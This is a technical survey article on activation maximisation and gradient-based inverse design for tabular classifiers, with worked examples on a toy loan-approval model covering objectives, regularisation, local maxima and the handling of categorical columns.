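# Activation maximisation for tabular classifiers: recovering a model's preferred inputs, and the limits of gradient-based inverse design

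## Tabular classifiers and the search for a model's preferred input

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying a trained machine-learning model. The analyst keeps the model fixed and adjusts the input step by step until a chosen output is as high as possible. Most of the literature applies the technique to image recognition, where the result is a picture. For a model that works on a table, the result is an invented row whose values show what the model responds to most strongly.

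In tabular data, each row is a case and each column is a property, recorded as either a number or a category. A classifier is a model that assigns each row to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose a bank has trained a small neural network on its past loan applications. Each row is an applicant, the columns are annual income, existing debt, years in the current job, missed payments and housing, and the classes are "grant" and "refuse".

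The network first computes a logit for each class, a score that can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. If z is the logit for "grant" minus the logit for "refuse", the probability of "grant" is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Logits of 2.0 for "grant" and 0.5 for "refuse" give "grant" a probability of 0.82, and so do logits of −3.0 and −4.5. Because a class can have a high probability even when its logit is low, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, maximise the logit rather than the probability.

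A canonical input for "grant" is a synthetic row that the search has adjusted to score highly for that class. The right-hand column below shows what one might look like for the loan network, next to an ordinary applicant. The figures are invented.

| | Ordinary applicant | Canonical input for "grant" |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income | 38,000 | 142,000 |
| Existing debt | 11,000 | 0 |
| Years in present job | 4 | 31 |
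| Missed payments | 1 | 0 |
| Housing | rents | owns |
| Logit gap z | −0.5 | 8.3 |
| Probability of "grant" | 0.38 | 0.9998 |

The row describes the network and may not match anyone who ever applied to the bank. This network is fairly unsurprising, since more income, less debt and a longer time in the job all raise the score. A canonical input with many missed payments would be a reason to recheck the training data. "Preferred" here means only "high-scoring". Neuroscience has a similar usage, and Zhu and Cangelosi recall the 1959 experiment in which Hubel and Wiesel found a neuron in a cat's visual cortex that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles.

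### Changing the weights and changing the row

A neural network combines the columns using a large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm called back-propagation works backwards from the error at the output to compute how a small change in each weight would alter that error. The training procedure then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, leaving the rows of the table unchanged.

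Back-propagation can compute derivatives with respect to the input columns as well as the weights. The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of an output with respect to each column. A positive entry for income means that a slightly higher income would raise the score. Activation maximisation changes the row along this gradient, computes the gradient again at the new row, and repeats, while the weights stay fixed. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, set out the symmetry between weights and inputs in a small table, roughly as follows.

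| Given | Solve for | By means of |
|---|---|---|
| Input and weights | Output | Ordinary use of the network |
| Input and output | Weights | Training |
| Output and weights | Input | Adjustment of the input |

Williams called learning and inversion dual instances of one mathematical problem, and noted that both generally have more than one solution. Satisfying many instances at once narrows the choice, as when training fits a single set of weights to thousands of rows. So does taking the solution nearest to a starting point. A search for one input has only one target to satisfy, so its result depends a good deal on the starting row.

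Papers describe the procedure as either ascent or descent. Zhu and Cangelosi perform gradient ascent on the activation of a chosen unit. *LUCID* (Mazijn, Prunkl and colleagues, 2022), a method for finding bias in classifiers, performs gradient descent on a loss that measures the distance between the model's prediction and a target output such as "a loan is granted". For the loan network with the usual cross-entropy loss, a step down the loss points in the same direction as a step up the logit gap z and differs only in length. The loss for the target "grant" is −log p, and its gradient with respect to the row is −(1 − p) times the gradient of z. The factor 1 − p is 0.62 at the ordinary applicant but about 0.0002 close to the canonical input, where descent on the loss almost stops while ascent on the gap would continue.

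With three or more classes, the loss also falls when the logits of the other classes fall, so descent on the loss can take a different path from ascent on one logit alone. The target output also need not be the maximum. For example, an analyst could ask for a row with a probability of exactly 0.7. Inverse design is the broader term for any search for an input that the model maps to a desired output.

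The term "canonical input" for tables comes from Mazijn and colleagues. Their procedure draws a random row, with each rescaled feature between zero and one, and takes 200 steps to reduce the loss. They repeat this for a thousand random rows and study the resulting collection, called the canonical set. They use many rows because a single optimised row keeps much of its random start and is hard to learn much from, while a column is easy to summarise over a thousand rows. This differs from images, where a person can see what is in one optimised image but has no good way to average a hundred of them. On the Adult data set, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the distributions of age, education level and weekly working hours all shifted upwards between the random rows and the canonical ones. The method's software package, canonical_sets, takes the target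 as a pair of numbers, 0 under "No" and 1 under "Yes", and returns a table of canonical inputs.

### Other ways to explain the same classifier

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) distinguishes interpretation from explanation. An interpretation translates an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into terms that people can make sense of. An explanation identifies the features that contributed to the decision on a given example. A canonical input is an interpretation because it concerns the class "grant" and no particular applicant. The paper does not count undocumented input features as something people can make sense of. If the bank's five columns were labelled only V1 to V5, people could learn very little from the canonical input.

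Feature attribution scores how much each column in one applicant's row contributed to the model's output. Well-known methods include SHAP, which perturbs the row, and Integrated Gradients, which uses the model's gradients. These methods suit an applicant who wants to know which of their details counted most.

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to a given row that changes the decision, such as 6,000 less debt. It shows the applicant what would have had to be different.

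A selected prototype is a real row that the analyst finds by running the classifier over past applications and keeping one that scores highly. It is useful when a bank manager wants to know which actual applicant comes closest to the model's ideal.

The canonical input is for someone who asks what the model responds to in general, whether or not anyone like that has ever applied.

In practice these methods share many techniques. *GRACE* (2019) explains single predictions of neural networks on tabular data by generating contrastive samples, which are closely related to counterfactuals. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) presents a generator of counterfactual rows that uses the classifier's gradients for guidance, much as activation maximisation does. Montavon and colleagues also describe how to move from the general case to a particular one by adding a penalty for distance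 from a chosen reference row. As the penalty grows, the optimised row moves towards the reference, until the two coincide and the optimised row carries no information about the class. They argue that it then makes more sense to ask which features of the reference row make it representative of the class, which is a question for attribution.

The choice between a real row and a synthetic one is less clear-cut. *DORA* (2022) treats both as products of activation maximisation, calling them "natural" if they come from existing data and "artificial" if an optimiser made them. A real row is certain to be possible, but, as Zhu and Cangelosi point out, the search cannot go beyond the data at hand. A real row can also include features that have no effect on the score. The bank's top-scoring applicant may own a house simply because people with high incomes usually do, even if the network ignores housing.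 In a plain gradient search, a column that has no influence on the score has a zero gradient and stays where it started, so it shows no consistent shift over many runs. Synthetic rows can therefore separate the features that affect the score from those that are only correlated with it in the data, though some of these rows are very odd.

### From network inversion to tables

Williams published a paper on this method, inversion, in 1986, the same year as the account of back-propagation learning on which he built. His test case was a much smaller version of NETtalk, a network that converted written English into speech sounds. Williams wanted to run it backwards to spell words from their sounds. His network had a window of three letters and learned seven short words, among them "can", "car", "con" and "won". He then fixed the weights, set the unknown letter units to a small starting value, typically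 0.1, chose a sound as the target, and adjusted the letters over about 50 steps. The vowel was often ambiguous when its sound arrived, because different letters could produce the same sound. Once the next consonant arrived, the correct vowel was the clear favourite in all his sequential experiments.

The input in this experiment was much closer to a table row than to a picture. Each letter position was in effect a column with a handful of possible categories, and each category had its own input unit. The optimiser gave every unit a fractional value, and Williams chose the letter with the largest value. Mazijn and colleagues used the same rule for categorical columns 36 years later.

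Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed the procedure independently and presented it as a general tool for examining networks. They too searched for an input that minimised the squared error between the network's output and a given target, and they noted that the answer is not unique and depends on where the search begins. Early inversion work also found a problem that persists in the method. Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024) recount in *Network Inversion and Its Applications* that digit-recognition networks classified unfamiliar digits well but often failed to reject random patterns.

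The name "activation maximisation" comes from a later line of work on deep networks. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues sought good qualitative descriptions of what the upper layers of such networks represent. Later authors, including Zhu and Cangelosi, credit them with proposing the technique. Gradients with respect to the input were already in use, but Erhan and colleagues applied them to hidden units deep inside the network. These units have no labels or desired values, so the natural objective is to make their activation as large as possible.

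In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) turned the search back to the output classes. They generated a canonical input for each class, an artificial image representative of it, and introduced the saliency map, a feature attribution that highlights the parts of a given image that matter for its classification. Both are computed from the same kind of gradient. Two years later, Google's DeepDream program made such images widely known. Optimising for "dog" produced pictures full of dog legs, ears and noses, merged in ways not seen in real dogs.

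The mathematics of activation maximisation applies to tabular data as well as images. The textbook chapter *Feature Visualization* gives the example of searching for the input that maximally activates a neuron in a network for credit default data. Biologists were among the first to apply the method to tables. In *Exploring Neural Networks and Related Visualization Techniques in Gene Expression Data*, Wilentzik Müller and Gat-Viks (2020) trained classifiers on a table of 2,441 samples and 414 genes, then generated a synthetic panel of 414 expression levels for each class. They believed they were the first to use such visualisation techniques to estimate feature importance in structured numerical data. Another gene-expression paper, *Unsupervised and supervised learning with neural network for human transcriptome analysis*, describes a cruder search on a cancer classifier. The researchers fed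 in a million random patterns of extreme values, worked out layer by layer which patterns activated the neurons most, and combined the results into a rating for each gene.

These biological studies used the optimised row mainly as a list of importance scores, one per gene. *Explaintable* (Bautiste and colleagues, 2023) also derives a feature-importance method from activation maximisation, to discard columns that a large tabular network does not need. Mazijn and colleagues instead examined the distributions of the rows themselves. *LUCID–GAN* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2023) kept the term "canonical input" but produced the rows with a generative model, partly because the gradient method does not apply to tree-based classifiers.

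The synthetic input has no standard name. Montavon and colleagues call it a "prototype", which can be confused with prototypes selected from real data. The term in *DORA* and in Zhu and Cangelosi is "activation-maximisation signal", and other writers say "exemplar" or "preferred input". People who work on network inversion often speak of inverted samples or inverse solutions. Research on inversion continues, and in *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) replaced plain gradient steps with a root-finding algorithm. They obtained images that looked like random noise but received near-perfect classification scores from every network they tried.

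## How gradient ascent on the input works

Gradient ascent repeatedly moves a row along its input gradient while the model's weights stay fixed. This works directly for numeric columns, but a categorical column such as housing must first be relaxed by replacing the discrete choice with continuous values.

### The steps of the search

1. Fix the weights and switch the network to evaluation mode, which turns off random components used in training.
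2. Choose the output or hidden unit to maximise, and define the objective J(x): the value of that unit for the row x, minus any penalty on the row.
3. Fill in a starting row.
4. Run the row through the network, then back-propagate from the chosen unit to the columns. The result is the input gradient, ∇J(x).
5. Replace x with x + α∇J(x), where α is a small positive number called the step size or learning rate.
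6. Clip any column that has left its permitted range back to the nearest limit.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the objective has almost stopped rising, or for a preset number of steps.
8. Start again from other rows and compare the results.

In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit has its own set of weights on the columns. The input gradient is the sum of these sets, each multiplied by the unit's influence on the output and by the slope of its activation function at its current input. A unit on a flat part of its activation function therefore contributes nothing to the gradient. The common ReLU function outputs zero for any negative input, so if every hidden unit has a negative input at the starting row, the gradient is zero and the search cannot begin.

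The starting input varies between papers. Erhan and colleagues drew every pixel at random between 0 and 1. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* started from an image of zeros on data centred at zero, and added the average training image back at the end. For a table, this is equivalent to starting from the average row. Wilentzik Müller and Gat-Viks started from a random row, after standardising each of their 414 genes by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

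Papers also differ in how they limit the input's values. Erhan and colleagues treated each image as a vector and rescaled it after every step to the average length of the training examples. They also tried keeping the pixels of handwritten digits between 0 and 1, but this gave worse results. They argued that a pattern meant to show what a unit detects need not be a valid image. That argument is weaker for tabular data, where a negative number of missed payments has no meaning.

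Reversing the sign of the gradient makes the method search for the lowest output instead of the highest. *NNVA* (2019) uses both directions to recommend input settings to scientists who run a simulation of yeast cells.

### Which quantity to maximise

A smaller version of the bank's model illustrates the choice of objective. It has two standardised columns, income x₁ and debt x₂, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The logit gap between "grant" and "refuse" is z = 2x₁ − x₂.

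The analyst could maximise the gap z, the probability p or log p. With two classes, the three gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. The gradient of log p is the gradient of z multiplied by 1 − p, the factor already seen with the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of p is the gradient of z multiplied by p(1 − p).

| Current probability of "grant" | Multiplier for p | Multiplier for log p | Multiplier for z |
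|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

The gradient of the target-class probability p vanishes when p is near 0 or 1, because the softmax saturates. A search that maximises p therefore hardly moves if it starts from an applicant with p near 0. Maximising log p avoids this problem because its gradient vanishes only when p is near 1, by which time the search has largely succeeded.

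Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the same derivatives for any number of classes. For feature attribution, they generally favour gradients of the probability, except for methods prone to vanishing gradients, which may do better with logits. This exception applies to activation maximisation because it has to follow the gradient at every step. They also suggest log p as a third option.

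Zhu and Cangelosi's reason for choosing the logit also applies with more than two classes, since the search can raise a class's probability without raising its logit. Suppose the bank adds a class, "refer to a manager", and all three logits are 1, so each class has a probability of one third. If the search lowers the other two logits to −4, the probability of "grant" rises to 0.99 although its own logit has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* maximises the logit for this reason, and reports that maximising the probability gave less striking images. Olah and colleagues offer another explanation in their 2017 article *Feature Visualization* (not the textbook chapter of the same name), which is that the softmax may be hard to optimise through. They too got better images from logits, but found that a strong generative model of realistic images removed the problem with probabilities.

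Maximising a single logit also has a flaw, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) describe in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function of the row to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily. Suppose the small bank model has a "grant" logit of 2x₁ − x₂ and a "refuse" logit of 0. Adding 10x₂ to both gives 2x₁ + 9x₂ and 10x₂. The new model makes exactly the same decisions, but a search that maximises its "grant" logit would increase debt (x₂).

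Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why logit gradients are informative in practice. They hypothesise that the logits of an ordinary classifier also act as a rough model of the data in each class. In their experiments on image classifiers, bringing this implicit model closer to the real data made the gradients clearer, and moving it further away made them less clear. On this view, maximising a logit finds the most typical input under the implicit model, which may reveal little about how the classifier separates the classes.

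The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), avoid both the vanishing gradient and the arbitrary shift. With two classes they equal the gap z, which is the simplest choice for a two-class table. With more classes, they equal the target logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits, so adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which traces the outputs of language models to their training data, shows that the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits does not vanish, however confident the model is. The input gradient can still vanish if the logits barely depend on the row. A search can also raise the log-odds by lowering the other classes' logits.

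Hidden units can also saturate, so Erhan and colleagues maximised the total input to a unit before its activation function, just as one can maximise a logit instead of a probability.

The Python library deepdow, for networks that divide a portfolio among assets, has a function that searches for an input that produces a chosen output rather than the highest one. It starts from an initial guess and minimises the squared error from a target allocation, by default making 100 updates with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each input. The user can pass a mask to exclude some inputs from the search. According to the documentation, those inputs keep their initial values, but the code multiplies them by zero before running the network, so the mask can only hold inputs at zero. The function also puts the network in training mode, which makes the output random if the network uses dropout,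 which switches off units at random. By contrast, *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (2025) keeps its classifier in evaluation mode throughout the search.

### A linear model worked by hand

The two-column bank model is a logistic regression with weight vector w = (2, −1) and no bias, so z is the dot product w·x. Because the gradient of z with respect to x is w at every row, we can solve the search exactly.

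Suppose first that the row x must have a fixed length ρ, as in the experiments of Erhan and colleagues. The dot product w·x equals ‖w‖ρ times the cosine of the angle between w and x, so it is largest when the angle is zero, which gives x = ρw/‖w‖. For ρ = 1, that is (0.89, −0.45).

Without a limit on the row's length, no row maximises z, because adding w to any row raises z by ‖w‖² = 5. The search keeps raising income and lowering debt until the analyst stops it, so the final values depend on when that happens.

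A regulariser gives the search a finite answer. Montavon and colleagues use the objective

J(x) = log p(class | x) − λ‖x‖²,

where λ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. For the logistic model, the gradient of the first term is (1 − p)w and the gradient of the penalty is 2λx. At the maximum they are equal, so

x* = ((1 − p) / 2λ) w.

The canonical input is therefore cw for some number c. Then z = 5c, so the probability is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−5c)), and c must satisfy c = (1 − p) / 2λ. As c grows, the left side rises and the right side falls, so exactly one value of c satisfies the equation.

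| λ | Canonical input (income, debt) | Probability of "grant" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.31, −0.16) | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | (0.92, −0.46) | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | (1.64, −0.82) | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | (2.41, −1.21) | 0.998 |

The model determines the direction in which the input moves, which is two units more income for each unit less debt, and the analyst's choice of λ determines how far it moves. A preferred income of 0.92 standard deviations above average should therefore be reported with the value of λ used, which was 0.1.

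Gradient ascent reaches the same answer step by step. The next table shows the steps starting from the average applicant, with λ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.5.

| Step | Row | Probability | Gradient of J at this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.50 | (1.00, −0.50) |
| 1 | (0.50, −0.25) | 0.78 | (0.35, −0.17) |
| 2 | (0.67, −0.34) | 0.84 | (0.18, −0.09) |
| 3 | (0.76, −0.38) | 0.87 | (0.11, −0.05) |
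| 10 | (0.91, −0.45) | 0.91 | (0.01, −0.00) |

After the first step, the classifier still contributes (0.45, −0.22) to the gradient, which moves the row outwards, while the penalty subtracts (0.10, −0.05), which moves it back. The difference is the gradient in the table. The two contributions cancel at (0.92, −0.46).

The penalty also shrinks any part of the starting row that doesn't affect the classifier's output. For example, the row (1, 1) is the sum of 0.2 times w and (0.6, 1.2), which is at right angles to w. The classifier's gradient never changes the second part, but the penalty reduces it by 10% a step with the settings above, so almost nothing is left after 50 steps. With λ = 0.01, the penalty reduces it by 1% a step, and 13% remains after 200 steps. Without a penalty, all of it stays in the final row and could be mistaken for something the model prefers.

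The same λ can put the optimum at very different distances from the average input, depending on the objective. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* subtracts the penalty from the logit, and doing the same with the gap z gives x* = w/(2λ). With λ = 0.1, x* is (10, −5), an income ten standard deviations above average. The gradient of z lacks the factor 1 − p, which shrinks the gradient of log p as p approaches 1.

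The division between direction and distance also depends on using a penalty on length. If the analyst instead only clips each column to between −3 and 3, the search ends at (3, −3), which reflects the signs of the two weights but not their ratio.

### Exact solutions for logistic and softmax classifiers

*Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2026) replaces gradient ascent with much faster solvers for models of this kind. The solvers minimise −log p plus λ/2 times the squared distance from a given row, so the paper's λ is twice the one above. The result is a counterfactual explanation if the given row is a real applicant, and the canonical input of the worked example if the given row is the average row.

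For a softmax classifier whose logits are linear in the columns, −log p is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not also a global one. Adding the squared distance makes the minimum unique, so every starting row leads to the same answer.

A search on the raw probability loses this guarantee. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada note that it seems to have a useless optimum very close to the given row. In the two-column bank model, for example, an applicant at (−2.4, 1.2) has a p of 0.0025. A search that maximises p minus 0.05 times the squared distance from that row stops almost at once, at (−2.34, 1.17), where p is still only 0.003. A far better maximum lies at (0.60, −0.30), where p is 0.82, but the gradient near the start is too weak to lead there. With log p in place of p and the same penalty, the search reaches (0.68, −0.34), where p is 0.85, from any start.

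For logistic regression, the solution lies on a straight line from the given row along the weight vector, so the problem reduces to one equation in one unknown, however many columns the table has. Solving it takes microseconds to milliseconds for 1,000 to 100,000 features.

With three or more classes, the canonical inputs for different values of λ do not all lie on one line. The displacement from the given row is a sum of the differences between the target class's weights and each rival's weights, with each difference weighted by that rival's probability at the solution. Those probabilities change with λ, so the analyst's choice of λ affects the direction of the displacement as well as its length.

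Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada solve this case with Newton's method, which uses second derivatives to choose each step. Each step normally requires solving a system of equations as large as the number of features, but they rearrange the problem so that the system is only as large as the number of classes. They tested the method on four data sets of images and news stories, with 784 to 131,072 features and 10 to 51 classes. The method took about ten iterations and between 1 and 100 milliseconds. The next best methods took about ten times as long, and gradient descent was far slower.

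This speed makes it practical to solve for a range of λ values. The researchers computed 100 solutions for a classifier of handwritten digits in about 0.02 seconds by starting each search from the previous solution. An analyst could publish such a series instead of a single canonical input to show readers how much the result depends on λ.

The solvers require linear logits, a squared Euclidean distance and columns that can take any value. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada leave constraints on the columns to future work, so the method doesn't handle columns with upper and lower limits. The method also doesn't handle models with a hidden layer, because −log p is then generally no longer convex. Exact solvers for tree models use different mathematics, such as integer programming.

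### Local maxima in nonlinear networks

In a network with hidden layers, the input gradient changes from row to row, and the search can end at different maxima depending on the starting row. Suppose the bank grants large loans to people with high incomes and small loans to people with low incomes. A simple model of this rule is z = x₁x₂, where x₁ is now income and x₂ is the amount requested, both standardised and clipped to between −2 and 2. The maximum, z = 4, occurs at two rows, (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The search ends at the first if the starting values add up to more than zero, and at the second if they add up to less than zero.

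Two common shortcuts fail on this model. The first is to start the search at the average applicant, (0, 0), where the gradient is zero, so the search never moves. The second is to average the two best rows. Erhan and colleagues list averaging as one way to combine several maxima, but here it also gives (0, 0), where z is 0. Their other suggestions, keeping the best result or showing all of them, are safer, but only showing all of them would reveal both kinds of approved loan.

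The choice of units also affects which maximum the search finds. From (−0.5, 0.4), small steps lead to (−2, −2). If the analyst measures income in units twice as large, a step of the same size in the new units moves income further, and the search ends at (2, 2), although the maxima have not moved. Olah and colleagues describe the general effect, which optimisation specialists call preconditioning. It changes which starting points lead to each maximum.

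Erhan and colleagues checked for multiple maxima by starting the search from nine random points for each unit, in networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts produced roughly the same pattern and similar activations. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, the search no longer settled on a single maximum. They suggested that the method had worked on the first two data sets because the inputs were relatively simple. A table with few columns may be simple in the same sense, but a strong interaction between two columns is enough to produce two maxima, so it is worth restarting the search from different points even on a small table.

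Random restarts may still miss a rare type of case. Olah and colleagues describe a method that starts from varied real examples, so that different searches begin near different types. Their own approach optimises several inputs together and rewards them for differing from one another. This showed that one unit responded to several kinds of ball, whereas a plain search had found a single example. The reward can make the inputs differ in unnatural ways or introduce unrelated details. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* instead trains one generator to produce a varied set of inputs for every class. A simpler option, which follows from Srinivas and Fleuret's analysis, is to add random noise to each gradient step so that the search moves among high-scoring inputs instead of settling on the nearest peak.

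### Many rows with the same output

Even a model with a single best direction gives the same output for many rows. In the two-column bank model, (3.2, −1.6) and (3.8, −0.4) both have z = 8, as does every row on the line through them. Moving a row along (1, 2), which adds one unit of income and two units of debt, doesn't change the score. The set of such directions is called the null space of w, and its dimension grows with the number of columns. A linear classifier with 414 columns and four classes has at least 411 independent directions in which a row can move without changing any probability.

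*A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (Wang, Valavanis and colleagues, 2025) classes network inversion as an inverse problem, like reconstructing a medical image from scanner measurements. Such a problem is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique and changes only slightly when the data change slightly. The unpenalised search on the linear model has no solution, because z has no maximum. A search for a row with z = 8 has more than one solution. The solution is unstable when an output depends only weakly on some combination of columns, because a small change in the target may then require a huge change in the row. The usual remedy is to add a regulariser, which selects one stable answer but introduces some bias towards rows with a low penalty.

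Wang and colleagues also describe an inversion method that treats the values in each hidden layer as extra unknowns and penalises any mismatch between neighbouring layers. This avoids differentiating the activation functions, which helps when they have kinks. The method requires activation functions of a particular mathematical type, which includes many common ones. The convergence proof covers only single-layer networks, and only when errors in the given output are small.

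Pattichis and colleagues have the opposite aim of exploring the full range of inputs that give one output. Their forward method starts from a random input and applies Levenberg–Marquardt, a standard root-finding algorithm that uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The method works on any architecture that has these derivatives. It is guaranteed to converge only if it starts close enough to a solution, so the last step is to run the result through the network and check the output. They ran it for at most 30 iterations on two image transformers, which are far more complex than a stack of simple layers.

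Their backward method works from the output towards the input, undoing one layer at a time. On the two-column model, with a target probability of 0.9 for "grant", undoing the softmax would give a logit gap of 2.20. The shortest row with that gap is (0.88, −0.44), which again lies along w. The method then adds a random multiple of the null-space direction (1, 2). Adding it once gives (1.88, 1.56), an applicant with far more debt than average but the same probability of "grant".

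In a deep network, the method repeats this at every layer. It requires linear layers and invertible activation functions, which excludes the ordinary ReLU. Inverting a layer can magnify small errors enormously. To prevent this, the method discards the directions to which the layer barely responds, so the inverse is only approximate. It also reports an error if a value grows without bound.

Pattichis and colleagues ran the backward method on digit classifiers with one, two and six layers. The one-layer network's images bore some resemblance to digits, while the two deeper networks gave the noise-like images described earlier. The six-layer network gave less recognisable images than the one-layer network even though it was more accurate, classifying 96.9% of validation images correctly compared with 91.5%.

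Testing optimised inputs on a second network can show how much they depend on the first. In *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances*, Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues (2019) trained two classifiers to the same specification on the same recordings of 35 spoken commands. They applied plain gradient ascent to 10,000 random inputs for each command, using the first classifier. The search reached the intended command 96.8% of the time, but the second classifier agreed on only 7.6% of the results. When they restricted the search to the outputs of a decoder trained on real speech, a learned prior, agreement rose to 67.5%. Most of the unrestricted inputs therefore depended on details specific to the first trained network.

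## Handling categories, units and linked columns

A table mixes years, money, counts and categories, and some of its columns depend on others. The pixels of an image, by contrast, all share one unit and range, and changing a pixel always produces another image. Gradient ascent does not account for these differences unless the analyst builds them into the search.

### Units and scaling

A squared-norm penalty adds up the squares of the column values, so its effect depends on their units. Suppose the bank's table also has a column for age, measured from the average age, and each extra year raises the logit gap z by 0.02. The search maximises z minus λ times the square of this column, with λ = 0.01. The optimum is the weight divided by 2λ, or 0.02 / 0.02 = 1 year above average. If the analyst switches to decades, the weight becomes 0.2 per decade and the optimum becomes 0.2 / 0.02 = 10 decades,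 or 100 years. The shift is 100 times larger, although the model's predictions and λ haven't changed. One factor of ten comes from the larger weight and the other from converting decades back to years.

Standardising removes this dependence on units, because a standardised age is the same number whether age is recorded in years or decades. It also gives the zero row a sensible meaning, because zero in each column becomes that column's mean. The penalty then pulls the search towards the average row, whereas in raw units it pulls towards a person aged 0 with no income.

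The analyst still has to choose a measure of spread. For example, among five incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 1,000 thousand, a rise of 10 thousand is 0.03 standard deviations and 0.01 of the full range, but one median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. A penalty measured in standard deviations would therefore be close to zero for this rise. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, rescale every column to between 0 and 1 by default, and divide distances by the median absolute deviation. They say users would ideally set the relative importance of each column. Dividing by the median absolute deviation fails when more than half the rows share a value, as they might for missed payments, because the deviation is then zero.

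Preprocessing can remove the gradient. *DISCOVER* (2026) points out that thresholds and discretisation can make the whole pipeline non-differentiable even when the model itself is differentiable. If the bank's software sorts ages into bands before the network receives them, a small change in age usually has no effect on the output. The analyst can then treat the bands as categories and search over them.

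### Relaxing a category

One-hot coding gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others. Renting might be (1, 0, 0), owning (0, 1, 0) and living with family (0, 0, 1). Plain gradient ascent can turn these into something like (0.7, 1.4, −0.3), which does not match any of the three categories. Mothilal and colleagues penalise values that do not add up to 1 and choose the category with the largest value at the end, but the penalty does not prevent mixtures, because (0.5, 0.5, 0) also adds up to 1.

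A softmax relaxation gives each category a number that the search can adjust, then turns these numbers into weights, just as the network turns logits into probabilities. *Generating and designing DNA with deep generative models* (2017) applied this to DNA, with four categories at each position. When the search ends, the method keeps the category with the largest weight, as Williams did with letters.

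Converting the optimised mixture back to a single category can undo the whole gain. For example, suppose two categories have weights a and b that add up to 1, and the model's score is 4ab. An equal mixture scores 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the highest possible value, but either category alone scores 0. A trained network can behave like this because each of its training rows contained a single category, so the data never constrained its output for mixtures.

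Rounding can also miss a better category. Suppose a third category has weight c, and the score is 4ab + 0.5c. From equal weights, the search moves to the half-and-half mixture of the first two categories. Rounding that mixture to either category gives a score of 0, while the third category scores 0.5.

| Weights (a, b, c) | Score of the mixture | Average score of real categories drawn with these weights |
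|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The right-hand column suggests treating the weights as probabilities and maximising the average score of the real categories. In the example this average is 0.5c, which is highest when c = 1. In *Bayesian Optimization over Discrete and Mixed Spaces via Probabilistic Reparameterization* (2022), Daulton, Balandat and colleagues developed this method for choosing experiments. In one of their illustrations, with one continuous column and one two-valued column, the rounded optimum reached only 86% of the best achievable score. Maximising the average avoids this rounding gap, because they prove that it gives the same best rows as the original discrete problem.

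The exact average has one term for every combination of categories. Ten columns with five categories each would give about 9.8 million terms, so Daulton and colleagues estimate the average and its gradient from random samples. The search can still stop at a local maximum, so it needs several starts. When there are few combinations, it is simpler to search the numeric columns separately for each one. The bank, with three kinds of housing, would need three searches.

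### Gumbel-softmax, straight-through rounding and embeddings

The Gumbel-softmax method, which *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) introduced, adds random noise to the weights to push mixtures towards real categories. For a category with weight πᵢ, the relaxed value is

yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ) / τ).

Each gᵢ is a random draw from the Gumbel distribution, so category i comes out largest with probability πᵢ. As the temperature τ approaches 0, each sample becomes one-hot, and as τ grows, each sample approaches equal weights. With the score 4ab and equal probabilities, the average score of a sample is 0.67 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.10 at a temperature of 0.1. The real categories score 0, so lowering the temperature brings the average closer to the real score. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes a trade-off for a variant that rounds each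 sample, where a lower temperature reduces the bias of the gradient but makes it noisier.

*Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) used Gumbel-softmax to extend activation maximisation to text. Its results suggest that the optimised texts activated the target neurons more strongly than the best examples from a simple search of a large collection of real text.

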